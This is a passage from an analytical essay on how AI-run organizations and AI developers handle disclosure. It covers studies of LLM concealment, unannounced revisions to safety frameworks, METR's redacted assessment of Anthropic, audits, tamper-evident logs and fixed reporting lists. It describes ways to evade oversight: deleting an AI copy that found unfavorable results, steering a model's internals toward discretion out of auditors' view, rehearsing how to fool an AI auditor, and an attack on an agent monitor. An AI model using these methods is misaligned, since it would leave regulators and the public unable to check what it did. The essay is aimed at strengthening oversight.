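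Many outsiders will use AI systems too, so premise 5 (the skeptical inference) depends partly on how those systems treat silence. In the 24-fact version of MixTalk, senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance. As receivers, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the missing facts at almost exactly their usual average. Similarly, investors in the first row of the five-firm table value a silent firm as if it were average.

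Some of this generosity was reasonable, because senders paid for each claim and might have left out a fact to save money. In the version with 12 facts, all five receivers marked the missing facts down somewhat.

Most of the models that were best at persuading were not the best at judging. Scores in the next table could range from −1 to 1.

| Model | Average score as sender | Average score as receiver |
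|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Five models are too few to establish Mahmud and colleagues' claim that the two skills are largely inverse, and GPT-4.1 mini was weak in both roles. Much stronger models have come out since. But the results are still a reason to test a model as a receiver before relying on it to read reports, even if it writes very good ones.

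Outsiders could become more skeptical of silence if many organizations ran on copies of the same AI system. If an investigation revealed what one of 1,000 such organizations had been hiding, outsiders would learn something about the silence of the other 999. Feedback of this kind helped receivers most in Jin and colleagues' guessing game.

### Learning something and leaving no trace

AI makes research cheaper, so an organization could no longer easily say that it couldn't afford a study. AI also makes it easier to violate premise 6 (the firm did not choose what there is to know). When Philip Morris stopped its nicotine research, its scientists still knew the results. An AI-run organization could ask a copy of its system to investigate a hazard, keep the result only if it was favorable, and then delete the copy, leaving no scientist who could testify.

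Language models have so far been bad at keeping secrets, though. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had models play the party game The Chameleon. In a four-player version, three players know which of 16 words is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The other three win only if they identify the chameleon and it then fails to guess the secret word.

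The three players who know the secret word could ignore it, give meaningless clues and always vote for the first player. They would identify the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess the word wrong 15 times in 16, so they would win 23% of games. Players running on GPT-5 identified the chameleon 64% of the time but won no games, because their clues were so revealing that the chameleon always guessed the word.

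Instructions to be more secretive hardly helped models conceal information. Directly changing a model's internal calculations worked better, so a developer could make an AI system more discreet without changing the instructions that an auditor would read. Models newer than GPT-5 may also be better at concealment without this change.

### What AI developers say about themselves

AI developers are probably the nearest thing to large AI-run organizations, since they use AI heavily and outsiders can see little of what happens inside them. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks describe which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them.

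*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Phrases like "may consider" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept a commitment, and a commitment that nobody can check is close to cheap talk, even in a formal document.

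What developers leave out is also hard to interpret. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made to the US government. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had poor security, and others may have kept the details of good security private to avoid helping thieves.

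The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models, found that transparency improved at first but had fallen by its 2025 edition. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether developers tell readers when they change their safety frameworks. It traced 12 revisions by seven developers and compared each material change with the developer's own announcement or list of changes.

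Zhu used two standards. Under the strict one, the developer has to make clear that a commitment changed and in which direction, while under the lenient one it only has to mention the commitment or the general kind of commitment. The table leaves out four revisions by xAI, which published no account of its changes.

| Revision | Material changes | Unannounced (strict) | Unannounced (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
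| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict standard, developers left 70% of these changes unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind's framework had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace to illustrate dangerously fast AI research. The company dropped the number from the new version, but described its thresholds as sharper in the announcement.

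This pattern doesn't prove that developers meant to hide anything, and Zhu doesn't say they did. The people who write announcements may be more interested in what is new. The strict figure also depends on a fine distinction between clear and vague announcements, and only Zhu and several language models did the coding.

The changes weren't secret either, since anyone with both versions can compare them. They resemble the small edits to annual reports that predicted falling share prices. But Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed a file's text without giving it a new version number or address. To compare the versions, a reader would need to have kept the old copy or find it in an archive.

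### New duties in California and Europe

California and the European Union now regulate these revisions. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish any materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to state how and why a framework changed and to send regulators the new version within five business days.

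A company could probably satisfy either rule with a sentence such as "We made our security requirements less prescriptive." By Zhu's strict standard, developers left 60% of changes unannounced in the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% in the five after. These figures provide no evidence that the law helped, though eight revisions are too few to show that it failed.

The rules on how developers use AI internally are even vaguer. California requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, and the EU code requires a description of how developers use their models. Neither specifies what information to include, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

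### The evidence Anthropic removed

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

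Readers can't see most of the reasons for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the missing parts include an analysis of what might slow progress.

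Anthropic's reason is plausible, because rivals would like to know how it makes research faster. But a company that wanted to hide its pace from regulators would remove much the same evidence and could give the same reason. The facts that would most help rivals may also most worry the public. Investors in Bertomeu and colleagues' model have the same problem with a silent firm, because they can't see how much disclosure would cost it.

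Anthropic's August risk report gives more reason for suspicion. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

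The public statement matched Anthropic's estimate but didn't show how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the private version and allowed it to publish this criticism.

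The terms of the investigation also made the silence easier to interpret. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. Readers learned from an independent source that they hadn't seen everything, and they also got the conclusions of investigators who had seen more.

The arrangement still leaves gaps. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR didn't examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

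### Auditors with direct access

An auditor of an AI-run organization would need to test the systems it uses, choose the questions and search the logs, not just read the organization's reports. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic couldn't have reported them because it didn't know about them.

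Human auditors could never read all of an AI-run organization's logs, but AI auditors might. They could also work in a secure environment that released only their findings, which would weaken the argument that an inspection would expose trade secrets. An AI auditor can be fooled, though, and if it runs on the same model as the organization, the organization can practice fooling it on a copy.

Access is also often voluntary, and developers have less reason to offer it the more they have to hide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with independent evaluations and legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers.

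### Records that are hard to rewrite

Tamper-evident records would make it harder to falsify old entries. In a common design, each log entry carries a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The organization could recalculate them all, but an outsider who regularly receives the latest code could detect the change. Zhu used codes of this general kind for the text of each framework in the study, so anyone can check whether a copy has changed.

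The codes don't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the log is complete. A carefully preserved invoice can still be fake. An auditor who wants to test whether the log is complete needs a record that the organization doesn't control. If a computing supplier billed the organization for 10 billion words of AI output last month and the logs contain 9 billion, the auditor can ask about the other billion. An organization that owned its computers could avoid this check.

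### Fixed lists of what to report

A fixed list stops an organization from showing its three best facts out of fifty. It also makes silence more informative, because outsiders can see which question has no answer. Charnock and colleagues propose a list for AI systems that developers use internally. It asks, for example:

- how long the systems usually work without human direction
- what share of changes to the process for training new models a human expert reviews
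- how the developer has tested its safeguards
- which uses it prohibits

Developers would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or other trusted outsiders. Most of the questions would apply to an AI-run organization with little change.

Fixed lists of what to report can go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting scores on two tests of AI ability, but note that the best models may soon score too high for the results to be very informative. Organizations may also concentrate on the listed subjects and neglect others, so an auditor should be free to ask about anything else.

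Zhu proposes that when developers change a policy, they list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also work. In the one redlined revision that Zhu checked in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries missed two. AI can produce a redline almost for free, so an AI-run organization couldn't reasonably object to the cost.

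None of these remedies replaces an employee who reports a fraud without being asked. An organization with hardly any employees would need another source of warnings, such as customers and suppliers who can easily complain to a regulator. Complaints led Bottleneck Labs to stop the invoicing agent.
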